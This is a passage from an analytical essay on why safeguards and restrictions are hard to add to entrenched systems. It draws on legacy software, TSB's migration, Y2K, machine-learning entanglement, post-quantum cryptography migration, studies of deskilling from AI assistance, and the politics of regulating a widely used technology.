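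A new safeguard may take only an afternoon to write, but it can break other programs that rely on undocumented behaviour. For example, a delivery-planning program might start at 2 a.m. because the order file has always been ready by then. If the file now has to wait for approval, the program reads yesterday's file and sends lorries to the wrong shops. Hyrum's Law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whether or not it is documented.

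Tests would catch the problem, but old programs often have none. Michael Feathers, in *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004), defines legacy code as code without tests. A programmer can write some afterwards by running a year of real orders through the old program, recording the results, and checking that the altered program gives the same ones except where it should pause. These tests record what the program does but not why. If it rounds every insulin order up to a multiple of 12, the results don't show whether a wholesaler requires that or somebody made a mistake in 1991, and the person who knew has usually left.

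The data format can also make a safeguard hard to add. The order record may have a code for "placed" and a code for "cancelled" but none for "awaiting approval". Engineers then have to update every program that reads the record, and any program they miss may treat a waiting order as cancelled. Finally, the chain may have little time when it can safely stop the system. If shops send orders all day and the program processes them all night, engineers may get one hour on a Sunday to install the change, test it and undo it if it fails. A partial installation can be dangerous too, as the trading firm Knight Capital found in 2012.

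These difficulties mostly make the approval step slow and expensive to add, rather than technically impossible. The programmer spends an afternoon on the change and then months finding out what else it affects.

### A 51-year-old system at the Environmental Protection Agency

Some old systems cannot accept new safeguards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, asked 24 agencies to name the old systems they most needed to modernise. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) scores the 69 systems they named and identifies the 11 in the worst position. One of them, at the Environmental Protection Agency, is 51 years old. Manufacturers no longer support its hardware, and it has known security flaws that the agency cannot fix without modernising it. The agency plans to finish that work in December 2028, nearly three and a half years after the report.

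The environmental agency has to replace equipment before it can add a safeguard to its system. The programming language is not an obstacle, since GAO does not count the system among the eight that use an outdated one. The Treasury's two systems, which are 59 and 51 years old, run on supported equipment, but they are written in COBOL and assembly language, which fewer and fewer people can maintain. The Treasury may be able to add a safeguard if it finds the right programmers.

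Replacement has been slow. GAO made a similar list of ten systems in 2019, and by February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three. Four systems on the new list had also been on the old one. Agencies had complete plans for only three of the 11, and the Defense and Energy departments had no plans for theirs. Money is part of the reason. The government spends over $100 billion a year on information technology, and agencies typically report that about 80% goes on running and maintaining what they already have. CGI, which sells modernisation services, reports in *Modernizing federal enterprise* that Congress is considering a bill, introduced in April 2026, that would make agencies list every legacy system and write five-year plans for them.

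### TSB's failed migration

Replacing a system is also risky. TSB, a British bank, was still renting its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds, when the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015. Over a weekend in April 2018, TSB moved its customers' records to a new platform built by Sabadell's technology subsidiary. The records arrived intact, but the platform began failing as soon as customers used it. Many could not reach their accounts, and some saw other people's. TSB did not return to normal until December.

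The law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for TSB's board, concluded in 2019 that neither the platform nor the subsidiary had been ready. TSB had moved most of its customers in a single step. Testers had checked the platform under load in only one of its two data centres, although the bank would run on both.

TSB put the cost at £330 million in 2018 alone, and about 80,000 customers switched to other banks. In 2022 Britain's financial regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. An organisation that must replace a system to restrict it should add this risk to the conversion cost. For the pharmacy chain, a one-in-ten chance of a failure on TSB's scale would add £33 million to the £100 million it expected to pay. That doesn't change the decision in the earlier example, but it helps explain why managers leave old systems alone.

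### Why the year-2000 repairs worked

Organisations managed to repair an enormous amount of old software before 1 January 2000. To save storage, programmers had long recorded years as two digits. A program that used subtraction to calculate the age of someone born in 1965 would get 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but 00 − 65 = −65 in 2000.

Programmers had two main remedies. They could expand the year to four digits, which meant changing the data format and every program that shared it. Or they could keep the format and add a rule for interpreting it, such as reading 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. This method, called windowing, was a compatible retrofit like the pharmacy's extra dose field. It was cheaper, but it only postponed the problem until the end of the window, and two programs with different windows could read the same date differently.

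The known fault made the work much easier to organise. Programmers could search for dates, and testers could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke. Everyone knew what a correct result looked like. A new safety limit on an old system seldom has such a clear test, because engineers may disagree about which cancellations the system should hold back.

The fixed date helped with both the politics and the coordination. Lobbying could not postpone 1 January 2000, so managers could not put the expense off to a later budget. Suppliers and customers faced the same deadline, so a firm that repaired its programs could expect its partners to be repairing theirs. Congress also passed a law in 1998 that gave companies some protection from lawsuits when they shared information about their readiness.

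The US Commerce Department estimated that the repairs would cost American business and government about $100 billion. The economist John Quiggin later argued that much of the worldwide spending was unnecessary, since countries and small firms that had done little suffered few serious failures. His objection is reasonable, but those countries often depended less on computers and also received repaired software from foreign suppliers. Some missed repairs did harm people. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from Down's syndrome tests. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a late retrofit across a whole economy is feasible, but weaker evidence that this one was worth its full cost.

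### What machine learning adds

Engineers can at least alter the parts of a conventional program one at a time, but machine-learning systems often don't have parts that can be changed separately. A model learns how much weight to give each input from all of its inputs together, so changing one input changes how it uses the rest. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, calls this entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

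The pharmacy's forecasting model can show how this works. Suppose it has learned to predict a town's weekly demand for a medicine as

demand = 2 × appointments + 3 × web searches,

and that web searches run at about half the number of appointments on average. A regulator then forbids the use of web searches to protect privacy. When engineers retrain the model without them, it makes up for the loss by giving appointments more weight:

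demand = (2 + 3 × 0.5) × appointments = 3.5 × appointments.

After the regulator restricted one input, the new forecast is right on average, but the chain over-orders in every town where people search less than usual. For example, a town with 100 appointments and only 20 searches used to get a forecast of 260 and now gets 350.

Models built on other models make this worse. If the forecasts run 20% too low, a second model may learn to compensate by raising every order. Replacing the first model with an accurate one then makes the orders too high. Sculley and colleagues warned that such chains of corrections can reach a point where improving any single part makes the whole system worse. They also described "undeclared consumers", other teams' programs that use a model's output without its owners being told. Wright's rule applies here too, but a retrained model can change its behaviour without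 anyone editing a line of code.

Safeguards can also be tuned to a particular model. Suppose the chain sends a cancellation to a human whenever the model's confidence score for it is below 80%. If a new model produces higher scores for everything, including its mistakes, fewer bad cancellations reach a human under the same rule.

### Replacing a language model in a working system

Organisations that build on language models steer them largely through written instructions called prompts, which become tuned to a particular model's behaviour. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5 (2025) describes what happened when the programming tool Cursor adopted that model. Cursor's prompt had urged earlier models to be thorough in gathering information. GPT-5 did this readily without urging, and on small tasks the old instruction made it search repeatedly for information it already had. Cursor's engineers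 had to soften the wording. This is a supplier's account of its own customer, so it may be favourable, but it shows that even a clear improvement in the model required changes to the prompt.

Small changes in format can also break the programs that receive a model's output. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same programming problems to two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the newer version added around its code, not from a loss of programming ability. An automated system that ran the answers unedited would have failed because of marks that a person would have ignored.

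Agents are even more sensitive because they carry out many steps in a row. If an agent needs 20 correct steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes about 82% of its tasks. If a new model fits the surrounding tools slightly less well and gets 97% of steps right, the agent finishes only 54%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent cannot recover from them. Many agents can, which reduces the damage. The effect may spread further as agents take over software development. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes development processes in which agents read specifications, test results and company policies as instructions for their next action. Someone who replaces the model may need to check how the new one interprets all of them.

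Still, replacing a language model is usually easier than replacing the environmental agency's hardware. Models accept ordinary text, and competing suppliers offer similar interfaces. Suppliers also retire old versions regularly, so customers get practice switching. A team with good test cases can run them on a new model and see within hours what has changed. Switching is harder when a system has many prompts and tools but few tests, as the Pentagon may find in rebuilding workflows in Maven, its targeting system, without Anthropic's Claude.

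### Whether AI makes old code cheaper to replace

The same models can also rewrite old software, which should lower switching costs, but the best-documented results come from companies with modern code. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out over a year. The language model generated about 74% of the 595 code changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as it had by hand. But Google had extensive tests to show whether a change had broken anything, and many legacy systems lack such tests.

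An organisation's total saving depends on what other work the migration involves. If rewriting code makes up 30% of the cost and AI halves it, the project costs only 15% less. If AI also halves the cost of writing tests and working out what the old program does, which make up another 40%, the saving rises to 35%. Models can do much of this extra work, so the larger saving is plausible for many projects. They help less with deciding which old behaviour to keep. A faithful translation preserves the unexplained rounding of insulin orders, but a tidier one may remove something a wholesaler needs. TSB's untested data centre would also have been a problem no matter how its programmers had written the code.

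Federal figures do not yet show a large effect. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that a federal fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 modernisation projects by June 2025. Eleven had saved a total of $13.5 million so far, although 24 expected to save a total of $1.06 billion. These figures predate the strongest AI tools, and the report measures savings from modernising rather than the price of rewriting code, so they are a poor guide to what a migration would cost today.

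AI translation can also replace one kind of dependence with another. Schieferdecker expects engineers to spend less time writing code and more time specifying what a system should do and verifying that it does. She warns of new path dependencies as control over the means of producing software becomes strategic. An organisation that moved off COBOL but could change its programs only with one supplier's model would still depend on that supplier to add a safeguard.

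### The move to post-quantum cryptography

A retrofit now under way, the switch to post-quantum cryptography, will test all of this on a much larger scale. Public-key cryptography protects most internet traffic. Its two main uses are key establishment, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and digital signatures, which let a computer check who issued a message or software update. The most common methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with methods designed to resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers.

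An organisation must first find where it uses the old methods, which are buried in web servers, card readers, routers and software from dozens of suppliers. Searching its own code will not reveal what is inside the products it bought. According to the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's classified and military networks, published a six-step list in December 2026 that starts with such an inventory. Suppliers may eventually make this easier. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a presidential order issued in June 2026, requires officials to define a standard, machine-readable list of the cryptography in a product. That guidance is due in March 2027, 270 days after the order.

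Some of the work resembles adding compatible safeguards to internet routing. When a browser connects to a website, the two can negotiate a key-establishment method, so an upgraded browser uses the new method where it can and the old one elsewhere. But connections to old equipment stay exposed for as long as a server still accepts the old method. Signatures can be harder to upgrade, because the check on a device's software updates may be built into a chip, where no update can replace it. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA tells organisations to identify equipment they cannot patch and decide what to do about it. The agency's guidance also suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet be upgraded, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

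Waiting is costly even before anyone can break the old methods, because adversaries can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple rule. An organisation is in trouble if

years the data must stay secret + years the migration takes > years until an attack works.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 5, and an attack is 12 years away. The secrecy period and the migration add up to 15 years, which is more than 12, so records sent in the last three years of the migration will become readable too soon. If the attack is only 6 years away, everything the hospital sends during the migration will be exposed too soon, along with everything it sent in the four years before the migration began. A faster migration would protect future records but not those that somebody has already copied.

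### What changed in December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately, after AI companies disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies and the government agreed that the public faced no immediate threat. Both companies had expected their own migration to be several years away, but they now aim to complete it in the first half of 2027, and sooner for their critical systems.

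The official deadlines stayed where they were:

| Date | Who must or plans to migrate | What | Changed in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Buyers of new US national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases | No |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | Yes, brought forward by years |
| 2029 | Google | Its own systems | No change reported |
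| 31 December 2030 | US agencies' most important systems | Key establishment | No |
| 31 December 2031 | US agencies' most important systems | Digital signatures | No |

The last two dates apply to systems that the June order classes as high-value or high-impact, excluding national security systems, which follow separate rules. Press accounts disagree about the deadline for the remaining federal systems. Otto reports that the order moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030, while Matishak and Martin report that agencies still have until 2035. The order itself sets no date for them.

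The announcements mainly changed the last term in Mosca's rule. Nobody has said publicly which algorithms are affected. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), infers that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. If he is right, organisations can no longer base their timetable on the progress of quantum computers.

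This leaves them worse placed than the programmers of 1999, who knew both the fault and the date. Secrecy gives defenders time, but it also makes it harder for a hospital to judge which systems to fix first. A government deadline can also move, unlike 1 January 2000. Anthropic and OpenAI's new schedule suggests that a determined organisation can migrate much faster than it had planned. However, both companies are young, with many engineers and little old equipment, and they have not finished the work, so their schedule is weak evidence of how fast an agency with 51-year-old hardware could migrate.

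The replacement algorithms may also need replacing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that no production system relied on. Shortly before the NSA's warning, the company published separate results on the mathematics behind the two main post-quantum standards. Those results do not break the standards in practice, but Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Security specialists therefore recommend crypto-agility, which means building systems so that engineers can change the algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. This costs more at the start, as Collingridge's corrigible options often do, but an agency that builds today's new standard permanently into its equipment may have to buy that equipment again.

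## Loss of the skills needed to work without the system

Easily changed software helps an organisation only if somebody can do the work, or judge the new version's output, while engineers make the change. The pharmacy chain lost those people at once when it dismissed its planners. Many organisations keep the staff and the manuals but gradually lose the ability to do the work without the system.

Suppose the chain had kept its planners to supervise the forecasting system. They would no longer place orders, so they would get slower at it and lose track of which wholesalers deliver on time. Some would leave for jobs where they could still plan, and their replacements would never have placed an order by hand. The chain would cancel its course in manual ordering because nobody seemed to need it, and after a few years its ordering manual would list wholesalers that had closed.

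In the earlier example, an immediate shutdown stopped being worthwhile once a substitute took more than 200 days to work. The invented figures below show how the chain could pass that point without any change to the forecasting system. Shutting the system down prevents £500 million of harm in every row.

| Years since automation | What remains of the fallback | Days to restore it | Cost of an immediate shutdown |
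|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Planners in practice, current manual | 5 | £110 million |
| 2 | The same planners, out of practice | 60 | £220 million |
| 5 | A few former planners, no course | 200 | £500 million |
| 8 | Nobody who has done the work | 360 | £820 million |

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes three ways AI can harm staff skills. Deskilling is the gradual loss of an ability someone already has. Never-skilling is the failure to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have taught it. Mis-skilling is learning bad habits from the AI's mistakes. Never-skilling is probably the most serious of the three when a restriction comes late. A planner who is out of practice can build on earlier training, but if a chain's staff never learned to plan, they have no training to build on and nobody to teach them.

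### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described most of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill that fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions. An operator who has spent a long time only watching may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth, and then cannot tell whether a fault in the plant or the clumsy correction caused the swings. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and classroom teaching is a poor replacement because people learn it by acting and seeing the results. Operators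 usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

They also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls the same difficulty "out-of-the-loop" and lists it among the risks of AI.

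Supervision is hard even when nothing fails. People can pay attention to a display on which little happens for only about half an hour, so designers add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. The pharmacy's proposed approval step would therefore add delay but little safety if the person approving cancellations cannot assess them.

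Bainbridge was also concerned that the automated plants of 1983, supervised by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. So an organisation that successfully switches its system off in the second year of use has only weak evidence that it could do so in the tenth.

She recommended that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she also recommended teaching general strategies. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

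Bainbridge's argument matters for work that has to continue, such as flying an aircraft or supplying medicines. Where stopping a process is cheap and simple, she recommended stopping it automatically, which requires no skill from the operator. She drew on human-factors research and examples but did not measure how quickly skills fade in a given job. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found the same problems despite faster and more reliable technology, but it relied on published cases, which could not show how common the problems were.

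### The Polish colonoscopy study

Some of the few direct measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy. A doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI tools can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

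Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the tool.

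The comparison covered 1,443 patients, 795 before and 648 after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, called the results a surprise and attributed them partly to over-reliance.

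The study was a before-and-after comparison with no group of similar centres that never introduced AI, so it cannot show what would have happened without it. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Different patients or more hurried doctors could have lowered the detection rate, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

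Other details also leave room for doubt. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could happen if their first results were unusually good by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. The rate with AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference was not statistically significant. A change in patients or workload could lower the rates both with and without AI, but so could deskilling if the AI made up for only part of the lost skill.

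Even if AI caused the whole drop, three months seems a short time for doctors to forget what they had practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI became less motivated and less focused when it was off. That would still harm patients, but doctors can probably regain their focus much faster than they could relearn what to look for.

### Later studies of colonoscopy and other work

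*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of what happens when doctors stop using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its levels in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

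| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was removed |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was removed |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the AI is withdrawn. This is encouraging for late restriction, because a hospital that withdrew the tool would be in a situation like Norway's rather than Poland's.

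But the trial can't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error allows for anything between a fall to roughly 23% and a rise to roughly 31%. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and nearly a year and a half passed on average between their first and last phases, so ordinary improvement may have hidden some deskilling. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found no decline in detection without AI, but improvement over time may have hidden a loss there too. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result "a reassuring signal".

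Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right for colonoscopy. Using AI also brings substantial benefits in some settings. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals, where detection rose among doctors of every skill level. A hospital that gave up the tool to protect its doctors' skills might therefore miss more adenomas overall.

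Evidence from other work is mixed and mostly short-term. *Borrowed or kept?* describes an experiment in which people took part in one writing session and then reasoned without AI twenty minutes later. Those who had followed instructions to adopt the AI's output did worse than people who had never used it, but those who had to commit to their own position before consulting the AI did not. Twenty minutes is too short to tell whether anyone lost a skill, but the difference suggests that how people use AI matters as well as how much they use it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* finds no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans.

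### The enrichment paradox model

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to predict when such losses become severe. Their model has three main quantities, each between 0 and 1. H is human capability, D is the share of work that people delegate to AI, and K is the AI's capability. Human capability changes at the rate

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first part is learning. People learn only from the share of work they still do, 1 − D. They learn faster if they already know something and more slowly as they approach mastery. The number α sets the speed of learning, and ε is a small allowance that lets complete beginners learn. The second part is forgetting, at a speed set by β. Delegation changes at the rate

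γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D),

so people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. The numbers γ and δ set the strength of these two influences.

The paper's basic settings include α = 0.05, β = 0.03 and ε = 0.01. With these settings, a team at 80% of full skill can stay at that level only if it delegates no more than about a quarter of its work. If it delegates half, its skill declines, which widens the gap between the AI and the team and gives the team more reason to delegate.

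Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people with some random variation. When K was below 0.80, people ended with more than 80% of full skill. At 0.85 they ended with 59%, at 0.90 with 16% and at 0.95 with under 5%. Skill fell most steeply near 0.85, which Park and colleagues treat as a critical threshold. A better AI can thus leave people much less capable. They call this the enrichment paradox, after an ecological model in which more food for prey destabilises both predators and prey.

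To estimate K, they divided AI scores on professional and academic tests by those of human experts. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025, so by this measure AI passed the threshold years ago. They accept that test scores may overstate how well AI does real work. The simulation's time steps have no fixed length in months or years, so it gives no date by which skills should have collapsed.

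Only some of the model comes from data:

| Part of the model | Basis |
|---|---|
| Forgetting rates for colonoscopy, flying, navigation and exam performance | One observed decline for each |
| Learning and forgetting rates for school mathematics | 102 national test results from 15 countries, with internet use standing in for delegation |
| The form of the learning and delegation equations | Assumed from general findings about skill and technology adoption |
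| Simulation settings for social pressure and the range of tasks AI can do | Assumed |
| The threshold, the slow recovery and the benefit of AI-free work | Produced by the model, not observed |

The forgetting rates are weak evidence for the model because some rate will fit any single decline. For colonoscopy, a relative fall of 21% over 12 weeks gives −ln(1 − 0.21) / 12, or about 0.02 a week. This treats the entire fall in the Polish data as lost skill. The rate for exams comes from students who practised with GPT-4 and then scored 17% lower without it than students who had not used it. The students who used GPT-4 probably learned less in the first place, which is never-skilling, but the model treats the difference as forgetting.

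The aviation figure has a similar problem, because Park and colleagues treat a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill. They also report that pilots kept their hand-flying skills well but had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation had taken over completely. That pattern does fit the model, and it suggests an organisation should check which parts of a job its staff have stopped doing.

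The mathematics results are a better test because they follow several countries over two decades. The model fits them closely with only three adjustable numbers. But many things changed in schools as internet use spread, and the paper says the results cannot establish a cause. It also describes the threshold as a hypothesis that still needs to be tested over time.

### How slow recovery would be

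The paper claims that a society that delegates work to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. However, its figures for recovery time conflict. One passage gives 77.8 steps, while a supplement gives about 2,000 steps for a return to half of full skill.

The equation supports the lower figure. With the paper's settings, people who start at 1% of full skill and delegate nothing reach 50% in about 78 steps and 80% in about 105. People who delegate everything take about 146 steps to fall from 80% to 1%. So with these settings, people who actually stop using the AI recover their skill faster than they lost it.

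In the model, people are trapped by their incentive to keep delegating, which is strongest when the AI does the work well and they do it badly. A restriction that forced everyone to do the work again would remove that trap, although the organisation would perform poorly while they relearned. Recovery also depends on ε, which Park and colleagues connect with documentation, training programmes and apprenticeships. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 shortens recovery from 77.8 steps to 28. If ε is zero and nobody has any skill left, recovery never begins.

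The paper also claims that keeping 20% of tasks free of AI preserves 92% more capability. In the simulation, with K at 0.90, this raises final skill from 0.159 to 0.305, which is still less than a third of full skill. Skill passes 0.5, the level the paper treats as necessary for resilience, only when people do 40% of tasks without AI. So the model gives some support to regular practice, but not to the idea that one day a week is enough.

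### Why people stop checking

A planner might want to stay in practice and still feel unable to. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes five ways of working with AI: accepting its output by default, auditing it before use, developing it jointly with the AI, reconstructing the reasoning oneself, or choosing among these depending on the stakes. People change approach according to how much they trust the AI, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Someone who values speed may check less because the output is fluent, then notice fewer errors and trust it more.

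Hila treats the choice between checking a system's output and accepting it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it. A planner who accepts every forecast finishes sooner than a colleague who checks, but if both accept everything, they get worse results than if both had checked.

Hila then extends Arthur's model of competing technologies. The payoff from adopting a way of working is

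quality of the results / effort + r × number of users,

where r is the benefit of working the same way as one more person. In Arthur's model the technology's own value stayed fixed, but here quality falls as more people delegate, because errors spread and fewer people can recognise them.

For example, suppose quality is 100 minus the number of users, effort is 5 and r is 0.5. The payoff is 20 for the first user and 35 once there are 50 users, even though quality has halved. People keep joining because the advantage of doing what everyone else does grows faster than the harm from worse results. If r were 0.1, the payoff would fall to 15 and some might leave. Hila offers no data, so we can't tell from the model which case is more common. The model also allows for a lasting minority who keep checking, and for employers whose rules make checking worthwhile. A small group like that might be enough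 to preserve a fallback for the pharmacy chain.

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Lee and colleagues extend the concern to whole countries. They use the term "AI lock-in" for reliance that weakens people's ability to function independently and leaves them exposed when AI fails or a foreign conflict cuts it off. They argue that this is already happening to individuals, societies and nations. They rely on detailed scenarios, which help with planning but give little indication of how likely a national failure is.

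### Skills that people recovered or no longer needed

Organisations have recovered lost skills, sometimes at considerable expense. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish nuclear warheads. GAO reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that nearly all the experts had retired or left. Relearning the process contributed to a delay of at least a year and cost $69 million. Part of the difficulty was that the process depended on an impurity in the original ingredients, which modern purification removed. Even complete records might not have mentioned the impurity, since the original workers did not know it mattered.

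The US Naval Academy had an easier time recovering celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the stars. It stopped teaching the subject when satellite navigation made it seem unnecessary, and resumed in 2015 over fears of attacks on those satellites. Textbooks still explained the method, and merchant officers had continued to learn it. An organisation can recover a lost skill much more easily if people elsewhere still practise it. If every pharmacy chain automates its ordering in the same decade, none of them can hire experienced planners from the others.

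Many lost skills never need to be relearned. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* points out that people have lost many cognitive skills over history, and that few would want to reverse the changes that came with the printing press. Offices that stopped doing long calculations by hand did not become helpless, because a broken calculator is easy to replace. Park and colleagues also consider calculators safe because they replace only a narrow range of tasks.

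The pharmacy chain might likewise need far fewer skilled planners if it could switch to a second forecasting system from another supplier. It would still need some, because if both suppliers trained their systems on similar sales records, the second might cancel orders for the same medicines, and somebody at the chain would have to recognise the mistake.

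## Political resistance to restricting a system in wide use

Even if the pharmacy chain keeps skilled planners, easily changed software and a second supplier, a restriction might still fail because people who profit from the system oppose it. In the earlier example, bad cancellations did £50 million of harm a year. Suppose that harm falls on 5 million patients, at £10 each, and a rule against automatic cancellations would cost the system's supplier £20 million a year in lost sales. The rule would prevent more harm than it costs. But few patients will spend a day campaigning over £10, while the supplier could spend several million pounds to defeat the rule and still save money.

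The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A patient who stays at home benefits from the rule as much as one who campaigns for it, so large groups with small individual stakes tend to stay unorganised. The system's benefits are also easier to see than its harms. Customers notice low prices every week, but a patient whose medicine is missing will probably blame the wholesaler rather than the system.

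Competition also makes voluntary restraint harder. Suppose three rival chains use similar systems, and each expects a safeguard to save it £5 million a year in lawsuits. The safeguard costs each chain £2 million if all three adopt it, but it costs a chain that adopts it alone £10 million, because its deliveries slow down and customers go elsewhere. Each chain would therefore gain a net £3 million if they all acted together but lose a net £5 million by acting alone, so all three wait. But they might support a law that bound them all.

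### Callander's race between policymakers and industry

In *Regulating AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference chapter, Callander (2025) describes the regulation of a new technology as a race. Policymakers can learn about many harms only by watching people use the technology. They learn faster as use widens, but wider use also enlarges the industry and increases its political power. By the time policymakers know which restriction they need, the industry may be able to block it. This obstacle is separate from entrenchment in Collingridge's sense, which makes a change expensive, because in Callander's account the industry can block even an inexpensive change.

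According to Callander, an industry's political power depends on four things: how many voters work in it and its supply chain, how much the public sympathises with it, how much money it has, and where its voters live, given the electoral rules. Political power therefore does not rise in exact proportion to sales. His example of rapid growth is the cryptocurrency industry, which used the high market value of its largest firms to become the biggest contributor to the 2024 American elections.

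Slowing the industry down may not help. Suppose, to use invented figures, that regulators will understand the harm from automated ordering once 5,000 shops use it, but suppliers can block any rule once 3,000 do. If 1,000 shops adopt it each year, suppliers will be able to block rules two years before regulators understand the harm. If only 500 do, the gap grows to four years, because slower adoption delays regulators' understanding by more than it delays the suppliers' power.

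Callander's remedies therefore try to stop market power from turning into political power. Legislators could give an agency, ideally a new one, clear authority over AI before they know what rules are needed, though he admits that the industry might capture the agency. Alternatively, regulation could keep the firms with the most money separate from the firms with many employees and a popular message. A divided industry would lobby less effectively, and rival firms might tell policymakers about each other's risks.

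Callander also argues that politics can lock in the technology of early entrants. The first firms to succeed gain influence first, and they can lobby for standards that suit their own approach. Later firms expect this, so they copy the approach instead of trying a better one. For example, the pharmacy's supplier might persuade regulators to write a safety standard around its type of model, and a rival model whose decisions were easier to inspect could then fail certification. In Arthur's model, users gain something from the dominant technology's popularity, but Callander sees no such benefit when lobbying causes the lock-in.

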